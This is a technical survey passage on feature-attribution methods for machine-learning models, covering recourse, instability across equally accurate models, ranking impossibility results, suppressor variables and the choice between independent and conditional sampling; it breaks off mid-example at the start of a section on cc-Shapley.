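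Their experiments used data on life expectancy by country and on home equity loan applications. For 100 test inputs in each experiment, they altered the features that a method had ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set those features to zero, the methods that switch features off or shrink the input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A benchmark that uses only one of these alterations will therefore favour the methods designed for it.

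For data with continuous values, Han and colleagues recommend SmoothGrad, the plain gradient or a similar version of LIME. This is sensible for questions about small changes. But a gradient can be zero at the input even if a larger change would have a big effect, as in the flat part of the curve that motivated Integrated Gradients.

### What would make an explanation informative?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation of a single prediction narrows down what the model could be. They start with all the models in some class, such as all decision trees, and keep those that make the observed prediction. From these, they keep only the models that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation counts as informative if this last step makes the set of models less complex. They measure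 this with Rademacher complexity, which describes how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

By this standard, the gradient is uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is differentiable. A differentiable function can have any slope at the input and still bend sharply right beside it, so the models that match a given gradient are as flexible as the full set. SHAP values are likewise uninformative if the model could be any decision tree.

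Explanations become informative under stronger assumptions. SHAP values are informative for shallow trees, and gradients are informative when the model's slope and curvature stay within low limits. An explanation is also informative if its provider guarantees that it holds throughout a region around the input. Günther and colleagues argue that without such assurances, one cannot deduce "any tangible information" from local explanations. They find it hard to imagine that these methods in their current form would satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions.

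That conclusion is stronger than their definition supports. A non-zero gradient shows which way the output will move if the change is small enough, but not how small the change has to be. This is a serious problem for a loan applicant who could earn another £5,000 a year, because the direction may reverse before her income rises that much. A lender could fix this by stating the range over which the direction holds.

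### When is it safe to ignore a feature with a score of zero?

A feature can affect a model's output even if its score is zero for everyone in the data. Many scientists discard the features with the lowest average absolute SHAP values, but *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this is not safe. The paper constructs a model with two features whose data lie on a ring. Feature 1 has a Shapley value of zero at every point of the ring, yet the output clearly depends on it.

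An invented example shows how the effects can cancel. A model uses the season in which a customer placed an order and the season in which it was delivered. Delivery is always in the same season as the order or the next one, and the eight combinations this allows are equally common. For these combinations, the model outputs 1 for orders placed in spring or autumn and −1 for orders placed in summer or winter. For combinations that never occur, such as an order placed in spring and delivered in autumn, it outputs −3 for spring and autumn orders and 3 for summer and winter orders.

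Half of the combinations that independent sampling creates here are impossible ones. For a spring order, the Shapley values come from these averages:

- knowing neither season: 0
- knowing only the season of the order: (1 − 3)/2 = −1
- knowing only the season of delivery: 0
- knowing both: 1

The season of the order contributes −1 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its score is 0. The season of delivery contributes 0 or 2, so its score is 1. The same cancellation occurs for every real order. A scientist who looked at the average scores would discard the only feature that matters for real orders and keep one that makes no difference to them.

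To fix this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores, so that the average includes the combinations that never occur. In the seasons example, the average absolute score for the season of the order then rises from 0 to 1. They prove that a feature's Shapley value is zero at every possible combination exactly when the output doesn't depend on the feature at any of them. If the average is small but not zero, removing the feature has only a small effect on the model's output over the shuffled data. They prove a similar guarantee for KernelSHAP, which holds even if its Shapley value estimates are inaccurate.

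Features that pass the test are safe to discard, but some that fail may still be irrelevant to every real case. The season of delivery, for example, also has an average absolute score of 1 after shuffling, because it affects the output for impossible combinations of inputs.

A large average absolute score also doesn't show the direction of the effect. If a model outputs x² and x is equally likely to be positive or negative, x is very important, but raising it slightly increases the output when x is positive and decreases it when x is negative. *φ-Table* (2025) proposes listing, next to each feature's importance, a coefficient that summarizes the direction of its effect, with an interval and a measure of how stable the coefficient is when the data are resampled. If the interval includes zero, the feature may matter without having a single direction.

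*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which compares signed SHAP values with causal effects, reports a simpler figure, the share of examples in which a feature's score has its more common sign. In a linear model with independent sampling, however, each feature's score changes sign at that feature's average, so the share can be close to a half even though the direction of the feature's effect never varies.

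### Advice that changes smoothly

The results so far concern what a reader can infer from scores. A designer with full access to the model could instead create scores to serve as advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that this approach also has a limit.

Fokkema and colleagues assume that a user can change her features by at most some distance δ and wants to improve the result by at least τ. A method is recourse sensitive if its scores, read as a direction of change, always point towards a reachable input that gives her this improvement. Only the direction counts, and if no reachable input is good enough, the scores can be anything. Many researchers also want scores to be continuous, so that two nearly identical users don't get very different advice. Fokkema and colleagues prove that, for every reasonable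 way of measuring improvement, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties.

Their simplest example is f(x) = x². Suppose the user can move by at most 2 and wants to raise the output by at least 2. She has to move up if x is above 0.5 and down if x is below −0.5. Between those points, either direction works. A recourse-sensitive score must therefore be positive above 0.5 and negative below −0.5. If it is also continuous, it must be zero somewhere between them, where it gives her no direction even though both would work.

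SmoothGrad gives this model a score of 2x, which fails at x = 0. Integrated Gradients fails more widely on the bell-shaped curve e^(−x²) when the baseline is 0 and the user wants to lower the output. Its score is the output minus 1, which is negative everywhere except at x = 0. A negative score is read as advice to decrease x, but a user far enough to the right of the peak can lower the output only by increasing x.

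Fokkema and colleagues also tested a photo checker that accepts a profile picture only if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. Darkening the background would have made one rejected picture acceptable, but no method showed this. The gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero. With a squared difference, this happens when the person and the background are equally bright, so the picture was like x = 0 in the previous example.

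Counterfactual explanations look for the nearest input the model would accept, so they always provide recourse if it exists. But they can't always be continuous, which means a small change in the input can sometimes change the explanation abruptly. For example, if a model rejects everyone inside a circle, two almost identical applicants just either side of the centre would get opposite advice, because the nearest way out is to the left for one and to the right for the other.

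In such cases, Fokkema and colleagues put recourse first, since the purpose of the explanation is to help the user change the decision. They also suggest listing several successful directions instead of one, which would let an explanation change more gradually between neighbouring applicants. The conflict disappears if the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two acceptable inputs is also acceptable. Linear classifiers satisfy this condition, but most complex models do not. (The next section covers other conflicts between stability and what people want from scores.)

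### Running the model on the changed input

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding exactly what you want to know, then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, a lender can add £5,000 to an applicant's income and run the model again to see whether the loan decision changes. The individual conditional expectation curves in the credit interviews come from repeated queries of this kind.

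Answering a broader question takes more queries. One can test whether any change within some range has a certain effect by trying random changes. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, a sensitivity of 90% takes about 5 queries for one feature but about 22,000 for ten features that can all change together. These figures match a search for a region that covers 40% of each feature's range. A random query hits such a region with probability 0.4 for one feature and 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500, for ten.

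The amount of computation is less extreme than it may seem, since exact Shapley values for ten features involve 1,024 subsets. With 100 baseline inputs, that comes to about 100,000 model evaluations, unless the model's structure allows a shortcut. But the number of random queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so this kind of search is impractical for an image with thousands of pixels unless the question is much narrower.

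Direct queries also require access to the model, which a refused applicant usually lacks. The lender could run the queries for her and then provide the information about variation that the European court described in the mobile phone case.

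## Do importance scores agree across cases, inputs and equally good models?

An attribution score describes one model and one input, but readers often apply it more widely. In the credit interviews, all nine participants assumed one applicant's curves would hold for other applicants. A scientist who publishes a ranking of risk factors hopes another team with the same data would find the same ranking.

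### Do local scores average to the global one?

Harel and colleagues say it would be confusing if a lender's model treated age as crucial overall, yet age played no part in the prediction for any particular borrower. To rule this out, they propose two properties:

- Value consistency: for every set S, the global v(S) is the average of the local v(S) over all cases.
- Importance consistency: each feature's global score is the average of its local scores.

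If the first property holds, the Shapley value also has the second, because it is linear in v. Marginal Contribution Feature Importance, which takes a feature's largest marginal contribution, does not. The proof uses a counterexample with two features and two equally common cases. (The paper misprints some of the numbers, so the table recomputes them from its local values.)

| | Case A | Case B | Average of A and B | Calculated from the average v |
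|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(feature 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | |
| v(feature 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| v(both) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | |
| Largest contribution, feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Largest contribution, feature 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value, feature 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value, feature 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Feature 1 contributes most in case A when it is added to feature 2, and most in case B when it is added alone. The local scores can use a different set for each case, but the global score must use one set for all cases. The global score can therefore be lower than the average of the local scores, but never higher. The theorem rules out only exact equality between the two. A feature with a positive global score must still have a positive local score in at least one case, so the confusing situation with the borrowers' ages cannot arise.

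Shapley values pass this test, but their averages can be useless. In a linear model with independent sampling, each feature's scores average zero over the population, because the scores of people above the feature's average cancel those of people below it. Averaging the absolute values instead, as the business papers usually did, loses importance consistency. A value function based on prediction error, like the global one in the first section, avoids the problem.

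### Must a perfect model agree with the data?

The second theorem by Harel and colleagues concerns the difference between importance to a model and importance in the data. A seemingly reasonable requirement, that each feature be equally important in the data and to any model that predicts the target perfectly, can leave no feature with any importance in the data. Suppose that in the earlier dataset, which has height in both centimetres and inches, the target depends only on height. One perfect model uses only the centimetres, so the inches score zero for that model and must also score zero in the data. Another uses only the inches, so the centimetres must score zero in the data too. Every feature then scores zero in the data, although height determines the target.

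Two common forms of linear regression, ridge and lasso, can make identical predictions with suitable settings but give the same column different importance. Both add a penalty for large coefficients. Suppose a quantity appears in two identical columns, and the prediction should rise by 4 for each unit of it. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 8 for coefficients of 2 and 2 but 16 for 4 and 0, so it splits the effect equally. Lasso regression penalizes the sum of the absolute values, which is 4 in both cases, and the software often gives the whole effect to one column. The other column then has no importance in the lasso model, although it is as important as the first in the ridge model.

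Conditional sampling avoids the contradiction by giving each column half the credit in both models, but it can give credit to a column that the model doesn't use.

### Small changes to the input

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains why researchers want small changes in the input to produce only small changes in the scores. Users often assume that an explanation for one input also applies to inputs they see as similar, and may make a bad decision if it does not.

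In 2019 Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou showed that this assumption can fail badly for image classifiers. They searched for changes to a photograph, too small for a person to notice, that kept the predicted label but moved the high scores to different pixels. The saliency map (a heat map of the pixel scores) then looked quite different. The attacks worked on plain gradients and on Integrated Gradients. In the same year, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues altered images so that their maps showed a pattern of the attacker's choice, with almost no change in the model's output. They traced the problem to the model's curvature and found that smoothing its sharp bends made the maps harder to manipulate.

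The one-feature model f(x) = x + sin(100x)/50, a straight line with a small ripple, is enough to show the role of curvature. Its slope is 1 + 2cos(100x). Between x = 0 and x = 0.0314, the output rises by only about 0.03, but the slope falls from 3 to −1. A user who relied on the gradient would conclude that raising x increases the output at the first point and decreases it at the second.

Some methods are less sensitive than the gradient. A Baseline Shapley score, for example, is an average of differences between outputs. If moving the input by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance, the score changes by at most 2L times that distance. This guarantee is weak for an image classifier whose L is very large, because a tiny change to the pixels can change its output a lot.

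But scores should sometimes change abruptly. If a model uses savings for incomes below £30,000 and debts for incomes above it, two applicants with incomes £1 apart on either side of that threshold should get different explanations. Fokkema and colleagues proved that a method for producing scores meant as advice can't always be both continuous and useful.

Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret proved in 2019 that completeness conflicts with another form of agreement between inputs, which they call weak dependence on the input. Their theorem concerns piecewise linear models, which include many neural networks. Such a model divides the possible inputs into regions, and within each region its output is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Weak dependence means that the scores are the same for every input in a region, as one might expect because the model applies the same formula to all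 of them.

They use a looser form of completeness, which requires only that someone who knows the scores and the input can work out the output. With d features, a region's formula has d weights and one constant, but the explanation has only d scores. The gradient, for example, gives all the weights but not the constant, so it is the same for 3x + 5 and 3x + 9. Any other method whose scores vary continuously with the weights and the constant will also give the same scores to some different formulas.

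The conflict is easier to see with the usual form of completeness. If the output is 2x and the baseline is 0, the score must be 2 at x = 1 and 6 at x = 3, although the formula is the same at both points. The theorem rules out complete scores that stay fixed while the output changes. Complete scores are not necessarily fragile, since in this example they change only as fast as the output does. Srinivas and Fleuret solved the conflict by scoring the constants inside the network as well as the input features, so that together the scores account for the output.

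### Why equally accurate models can disagree

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) summarizes later research. Fisher and colleagues defined the Rashomon set as all models that perform within a small tolerance of the best, and showed that a feature's importance can vary substantially across the set. Brunet and colleagues found that models with nearly the same accuracy can give the same feature scores with opposite signs.

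When features are correlated, models that fit about equally well can easily rank them differently. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.98. One model outputs 2.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ and another outputs 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂, so x₁ ranks higher in the first and x₂ in the second. Their outputs differ by x₁ − x₂, which has a standard deviation of 0.2, while the outputs themselves have a standard deviation of about 4. If the target is noisy, the data may not show which model is better.

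The training method can turn a small difference into a large one. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, and each new tree is fitted to the remaining errors. If the first tree happens to split on x₁, there is less left for x₂ to explain, so later trees tend to split on x₁ too. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, derive a formula for how much more often the trees use the favoured feature. For a correlation of 0.9, it predicts a ratio of 5.3, but they measured 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep, so the effect exists but the formula overstates it. In a random forest, the program trains each tree separately, so the advantages of x₁ in some trees and x₂ in others tend to cancel out.

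### A theorem about rankings

Caraker and colleagues are independent researchers whose preprint, dated 22 May 2026, claims that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. They define the three properties as follows:

- Faithful to a model: the ranking puts feature i above feature j whenever the model gives i a higher global score.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
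- Complete: for any two features, the ranking puts one above the other. (This has nothing to do with scores summing to a total.)

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. The proof takes two such models, f and g, where f scores feature i higher and g scores feature j higher. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say i above j. If the ranking is stable, it also puts i above j for g, so it isn't faithful to g, which scores j higher.

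The proof doesn't need completeness. By the definition above, a ranking faithful to f must put i above j, and a ranking faithful to g must put j above i, so no single ranking can be faithful to both. Caraker and colleagues present the result as a choice of any two of the three properties, but this works only with a weaker definition of faithfulness, which lets a ranking tie two features but not reverse the model's order. A ranking with ties can then be faithful and stable, but it is incomplete.

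Either way, the theorem means that one ranking cannot match two models that rank features differently. Caraker and colleagues show that equally accurate models do differ in this way if two features play identical roles in the data. Swapping the two inputs of any trained model that scores them differently produces a model that is just as accurate on the whole population, but with the two scores exchanged.

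This argument does not rely on correlation, so it also applies to two independent features with the same effect on the target. Correlation matters because it allows the two scores to be far apart without much loss of accuracy. But correlated features with clearly different effects may keep the same order in every good model. The title's phrase "under collinearity" (strong correlation between features) is therefore a loose description of when the problem arises.

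Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. They report 305 theorems and 16 axioms, though only 80 of the theorems have proofs of five or more lines. The main theorem needs no axioms beyond the assumption that the models disagree. The boosting formula rests on further axioms about how trees behave, and Lean can confirm that the formula follows from them but not that they hold for real trees. One of these axioms is that a feature's score is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. In tests, the ratio of score to splits varied from feature to feature by about 35% for the simplest trees and about 66% for deeper ones.

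AI agents wrote most of the Lean proofs, but this does not make the accepted proofs less reliable, because Lean checks proofs the same way regardless of who wrote them. During the work, the team also found and corrected two contradictions in the original axioms. On the project page for *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker later reported 357 theorems and 6 axioms, and listed the paper as a submission to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. Nobody outside the team seems to have published a review of the work. The main proof is short enough for readers to check themselves, but the broader claims about averaging and the experiments need independent review.

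### How often do rankings change?

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted tree models on a standard dataset of breast tumours, changing the random seed each time. Two features, the largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei, had a correlation of 0.98, and their order had a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% of a coin toss. Two other features with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance had a flip rate of 2%. The 48% is less serious than it sounds, because the average scores of the perimeter and the area were almost equal, at 0.940 and 0.901, which a ranking doesn't show.

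The seed also changed which patients were in the training and test sets. When the researchers fixed both sets, the share of feature pairs with a flip rate above 10% fell from 37% to 23%. For neural networks, the share was 87%. Part of that could come from KernelSHAP's sampling error, but repeated runs on a single network produced a share of only 11%.

In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair whose order of importance flipped in more than 10% of 20 models. Caraker and colleagues call this a conservative estimate, because 20 models are too few to detect many unstable pairs. But a dataset needs only one such pair to count, and some have thousands. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. A large dataset could easily cross the threshold by chance, so the survey is a poor measure of how much of a typical ranking is unreliable.

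The consequences for individuals may be greater. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, 43.2% of 6,602 refused loan applicants would have received a different main reason from at least one of 25 models. But on real data from 32,581 loans, the researchers found no unstable pairs, because the correlated features differed clearly in importance. Even in the simulation, each reason may correctly describe the model that produced it. A lender that must disclose the factors it actually considered can use its own model's scores, but it can't claim that the main reason they give is the only one the data support.

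*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) found similar disagreement among models that predict how companies transport goods. It compared lists of the five most important features out of 47, measuring overlap as the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. When the same kind of model was trained repeatedly, the overlap was 0.80 for boosted trees, 0.76 for random forests and 0.38 for a basic neural network. Between different kinds of model, it averaged 0.44, which is about what two lists get when they share three of their five features. The correlations between full rankings were higher, at 0.83 to 0.98, but only because most features had very little importance in every model. The models' accuracies were close but not equal, differing by up to four percentage points. Boosted trees were at least as consistent as random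 forests, contrary to what the theory of boosting above would suggest.

There is less evidence for language models. Caraker and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, five times to classify the sentiment of reviews, and ranked words by how much attention they received from the model's layers. Of the pairs of neighbouring words, 14.5% had a flip rate above 10%, but with five models, one disagreeing model is enough to pass that threshold. Attention is also not an attribution score in the sense of the theorem, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

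When equally good models disagree about which features are important, a company could train many of them and report the one whose important features look most acceptable, without losing accuracy. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) calls this explanation hackability. The paper finds the feature that the most near-optimal models rank among their top k, and measures hackability as the share of models that don't rank it there. If 70% of the models do, the hackability is 0.3. A low value can be falsely reassuring, because every model may agree on one dominant feature and still disagree about all the others.

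### Different methods for the same model

Different methods can give conflicting scores for the same model and input. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about this "disagreement problem" and compared six methods on four datasets. They measured agreement in several ways, including the share of top features that two methods have in common and the share that also match in rank or sign. For example, if one method ranks income first, debt second and age third, and another ranks debt first, income second and savings third, they share two of their top three features, but neither shared feature has the same rank in both lists.

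The methods often disagreed by these measures. Many practitioners had no principled way to choose between them, and some trusted the one they preferred. Methods can disagree without any of them being faulty. As the previous section showed for a linear model, a gradient and a SHAP value can have opposite signs and both be correct. They measure different things, so their average would measure neither.

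### Averages and partial rankings

Averaging over models makes more sense, because the scores then all measure the same thing. Caraker and colleagues propose training many models and averaging each feature's mean absolute SHAP value across them, a method they call DASH. The average describes what the training procedure tends to learn, but it doesn't explain a particular prediction by the model that a lender or hospital uses. That model may rely much more on one of two correlated features than the average suggests.

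The number of models needed depends on how close the features are. Let Δ be the difference between two features' average scores over all possible training runs, and σ the standard deviation of that difference from one model to another. To keep the probability of the wrong order below 5%, the number of models M must be at least:

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

For the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M is about 120. In the experiment, the flip rate was 29.8% with 25 models and zero with 50. But the researchers had only 50 models in total, so the rate may have reached zero because they compared the same set of models with itself.

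If two features are interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough to rank them. Their averages will still differ slightly by chance, so their order will be random. Averaging therefore needs a rule for declaring ties. Caraker and colleagues recommend testing whether the difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. When it isn't, they suggest reporting the total importance of the correlated group and describing its members as interchangeable.

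Switching to conditional sampling doesn't remove the need for ties. It gives two almost identical features almost the same score in every model, but tiny differences can still reverse their order. Caraker and colleagues argue that the conflict remains whenever the two features have equal causal effects. Their companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), leaves experiments with conditional SHAP values to future work.

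Gabriel Laberge and colleagues proposed in 2023 to report only the orderings on which all the good models agree. Suppose three models give income, debt and age these scores:

| | Income | Debt | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 2 |

All three rank income and debt above age, but they disagree about which of the two comes first. The report would therefore give a partial order, which places both above age and leaves their order open. Unlike an average, a partial order includes only the rankings on which all the good models agree. A looser tolerance for what counts as a good model can remove rankings but never add them, because more models then have to agree.

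## Is a feature that matters to the model related to the outcome in the world?

Researchers often treat a high importance score as a clue about the world, as many of the business papers did. They assume at least that an important feature is statistically related to the outcome, but this can be false even for a perfect model.

### Useful but unrelated

Suppose a machine has to work out how much flour is in a bowl. It knows x₁, the weight of the bowl with the flour in it, and x₂, the weight of the empty bowl. Let y be the amount of flour and d the weight of the bowl, both measured as differences from their averages. Then:

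x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

Assume that people choose their bowls without regard to the amount of flour, so y and d are independent, and that each has a variance of 1. The perfect predictor is x₁ − x₂, which equals y. Its coefficients for x₁ and x₂ are 1 and −1, which are equal in size, but the weight of the bowl alone gives no information about the amount of flour.

Without x₂, the best linear predictor is x₁/2. Its error is y − (y + d)/2 = (y − d)/2, which has a variance of 1/2. Including the bowl's weight removes this error. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable, because it improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

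The rules from the first section give x₂ different importance scores. If v(S) is how much the features in S can reduce the error variance, x₂ scores 0 alone, 1/2 by removal, 1/2 by largest contribution and 1/4 by the Shapley value. Only the score for x₂ alone reflects that it is unrelated to the flour.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical case with the same structure. A disease is equally common in men and women, but a blood marker for it has a different normal level in each sex. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct the marker. A clinician who sees that sex has a high score may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease. Another clinician, who knows that it doesn't, may wrongly conclude that the model is faulty.

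### The statistical association property

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that methods should satisfy the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives a non-zero score only to features that are statistically related to the target. It may still give zero to a related feature, for instance because the model ignores it.

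Many popular methods fail this test in the flour example. The table shows what their formulas give for the model x₁ − x₂. The entry for conditional sampling assumes that y and d are normally distributed.

| Method | Score of the bowl's weight, x₂ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 |
| Permutation test, using squared error | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros | −d |
| SHAP with independent sampling | −d |
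| SHAP with conditional sampling | (y − d)/4 |
| Pattern | 0 |
| FIRM | 0 |

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived such results for a more general version, in which the target is one of two classes and the two features share only part of their noise. They found that LIME, counterfactual explanations and partial dependence plots also fail. Partial dependence plots show the average output as one feature varies and the others are drawn independently of it.

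Pattern, a method for linear models, scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, the output y has no covariance with d, so d scores zero. FIRM, the feature importance ranking measure, groups inputs by their value for one feature and measures how much the average output differs between the groups. People with heavy bowls have as much flour on average as people with light ones, so the bowl's weight scores zero under FIRM too.

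Both methods pass because they relate one feature at a time to the output, using inputs that really occur. SHAP with conditional sampling also accounts for the correlations in the data, but it gives the suppressor credit because it measures what x₂ adds once x₁ is known, which is how a suppressor helps. Wilming and colleagues found one version of the Shapley value that passes, based on the share of variance explained, but only if all the values come from a single trained model. If a separate model is trained for each set of features, the suppressor gets credit again.

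Looking only at the highest scores doesn't solve the problem. If x₂ recorded a third of the bowl's weight, the perfect predictor would be x₁ − 3x₂, so the unrelated feature would have the larger weight. (This also shows how much a weight depends on a feature's units.)

### A test with planted features

To see how the methods behave on trained models, Wilming, Budding and colleagues created images in which they knew which pixels were related to the class. Each image had 8 × 8 pixels and belonged to one of two classes, which affected the pixels in the upper left and lower left corners. A separate source of noise affected the upper left and upper right corners, and all the pixels contained some further noise. The upper right corner was therefore unrelated to the class, but a classifier could use it to reduce the noise in the upper left.

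They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. At the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost always right. They then measured how well each method's scores separated the pixels related to the class from the rest. Their main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen related pixel has a higher absolute score than a randomly chosen unrelated one. This probability is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

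LIME and the permutation methods levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP did moderately well, and Pattern and FIRM came close to 1 at the strongest signal. The permutation methods gave much less importance to the lower left corner, which contained a clean signal, than to the upper right corner, which contained none.

The near-perfect results for Pattern and FIRM are to be expected, because the benchmark defines a correct explanation by the statistical relation between a pixel and the class, and both methods measure almost exactly that in linear data like these. The low figure for the permutation methods doesn't show that they misdescribed the classifiers, which did use the upper right corner. The experiment does show that a reader who took the highest-scoring pixels to be related to the class would often have been wrong. Wilming and colleagues don't claim that their figures hold generally, and say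 it is hard to estimate how much suppressors affect explanations in practice.

### What the model really depends on

The opposing view is that the scores for x₂ are correct. If someone enters a bowl weight that is 1 unit too high, the model's estimate of the flour falls by 1. An engineer who wants to know what could make the model fail needs to know this, and she wouldn't learn it from a score of zero. If she removed x₂ because of that score, the error variance would rise from 0 to 1/2.

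Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that knowing which inputs influence a model can help with debugging. But they object that x₁ and x₂ are correlated and can't be changed separately, so changing only one of them in an experiment shows little about how the model behaves in normal use. Whether they are right depends on whether the change is in the world or only in the model's input. If a cook switches to a heavier bowl, x₁ and x₂ rise together and the estimate stays the same. If she mistypes the bowl's weight, only x₂ changes and the estimate is wrong.

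Advice that changes a model's estimate may not change the real outcome. A counterfactual explanation might correctly tell a cook that entering a lower bowl weight would raise the estimate, but doing so would not give her more flour. Haufe and colleagues consider it irresponsible to use such advice to try to change the real outcome, for example by treating a symptom in the hope of curing the disease that causes it.

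This question also matters for audits. Haufe and colleagues discuss a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict performance at work, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another feature. Suppose that interviewers rate men 5 points too high, and the model subtracts 5 points from men's ratings. Sex then has a non-zero importance score, although the model uses it to correct a bias. An auditor who saw only that score could not tell this model from one that discriminates.

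Another objection is that the statistical association property is too strict, because it counts a feature as related to the target only if the feature is related on its own, and not if it is related given the other features. In the earlier XOR example with four equally common combinations, a method with the property must give both features a score of zero, although together they determine the target completely. Similarly, the bowl's weight, a suppressor, is strongly relevant to the amount of flour by Kohavi and John's definition, because knowing it changes the prediction when the total weight is known.

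### The case for defining the problem first

Haufe and colleagues believe the suppressor problem arises because researchers usually invent a method and show that it gives sensible results on some examples, without defining a correct explanation. LIME's inventors, for instance, did not define which features LIME ought to highlight, so whatever it highlights counts as important. The axioms for Integrated Gradients and similar methods are useful checks, but Haufe and colleagues point out that a method can satisfy them even if it is unclear what to conclude from its scores.

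Haufe and colleagues argue that no single explanation can meet the needs of three people: a regulator who wants to know whether race or sex unduly affects hiring decisions, a physician who wants to know whether a clinical model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer who wants to find unused features and remove them. They propose first finding out what people need to know, then turning each need into a formal problem, designing a method for it, and testing the method both with proofs and on data where the correct answer is known. They think researchers should improve other qualities, such as stability, only after these steps.

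This is a good argument against treating any one score as a general measure of importance, but it also counts against using the statistical association property as a general test. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary for diagnosing models, making scientific discoveries and choosing interventions. It is the right requirement for someone who will read a high score as evidence that a feature, taken alone, is associated with the outcome, but not for the developer in their example, because she needs suppressors to get non-zero scores. Harel and colleagues' theorem on importance in the data and in perfect models, described in the previous section, gives another reason to separate the question of whether a feature matters to the model from the question of whether it is related to the outcome.

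### Independent or conditional sampling?

The dispute over how to fill in absent features is partly a dispute about which question to answer. Janzing and colleagues give an example in which two features are always equal, and are 0 or 1 equally often. The model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. For the input (1, 1), the two kinds of sampling give these values and Shapley scores:

| Sampling | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
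|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Under conditional sampling, learning that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is also 1, so x₂ gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

Janzing and colleagues object to this result because they treat a model's inputs as the causes of its output. They distinguish the real features of a person or object from the numbers the model receives. To measure the effect of some of those numbers, they would set them to chosen values and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, which is what independent sampling does. This requires no knowledge of how the real features affect one another. The original SHAP paper defined the values with conditional sampling and used independent sampling as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think independent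 sampling was the correct definition and that attempts to improve the approximation were a mistake.

Papers that support conditional sampling, including *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2021), argue that scores should depend only on inputs that can occur. In this example, independent sampling also evaluates the model at (1, 0) and (0, 1), inputs that never occur. This is harmless if the model outputs x₁, but the earlier seasons example showed that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs can cancel out the score of a feature that matters for every real case.

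Chen and colleagues say the choice of sampling method depends on whether the scores should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". In their gene test, they also tried a third option. They kept independent sampling but replaced the sparse model with an elastic net, a form of linear regression that tends to share weight among correlated features. The new model spread the credit among related genes. A scientist who wants to know which features matter in the data can therefore change the model instead of the sampling. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice of sampling method "a source of controversy".

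Neither side's scores show whether a feature is related to the outcome. In the flour example, when y = 1 and d = −1, the bowl is lighter than average, the total weight is exactly average, and the perfect model outputs 1. Independent sampling attributes all of this output to the bowl's weight, while conditional sampling attributes half to each feature. Conditional sampling is true to the data only in that it preserves the correlations between features, so it can still credit a feature that is unrelated to the target.

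### Adding causal knowledge

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, try to give suppressors a score of zero without judging every feature in isolation. They start with a patient who has a blood test for diabetes but has eaten breakfast beforehand. In their simplified model, the glucose reading is:

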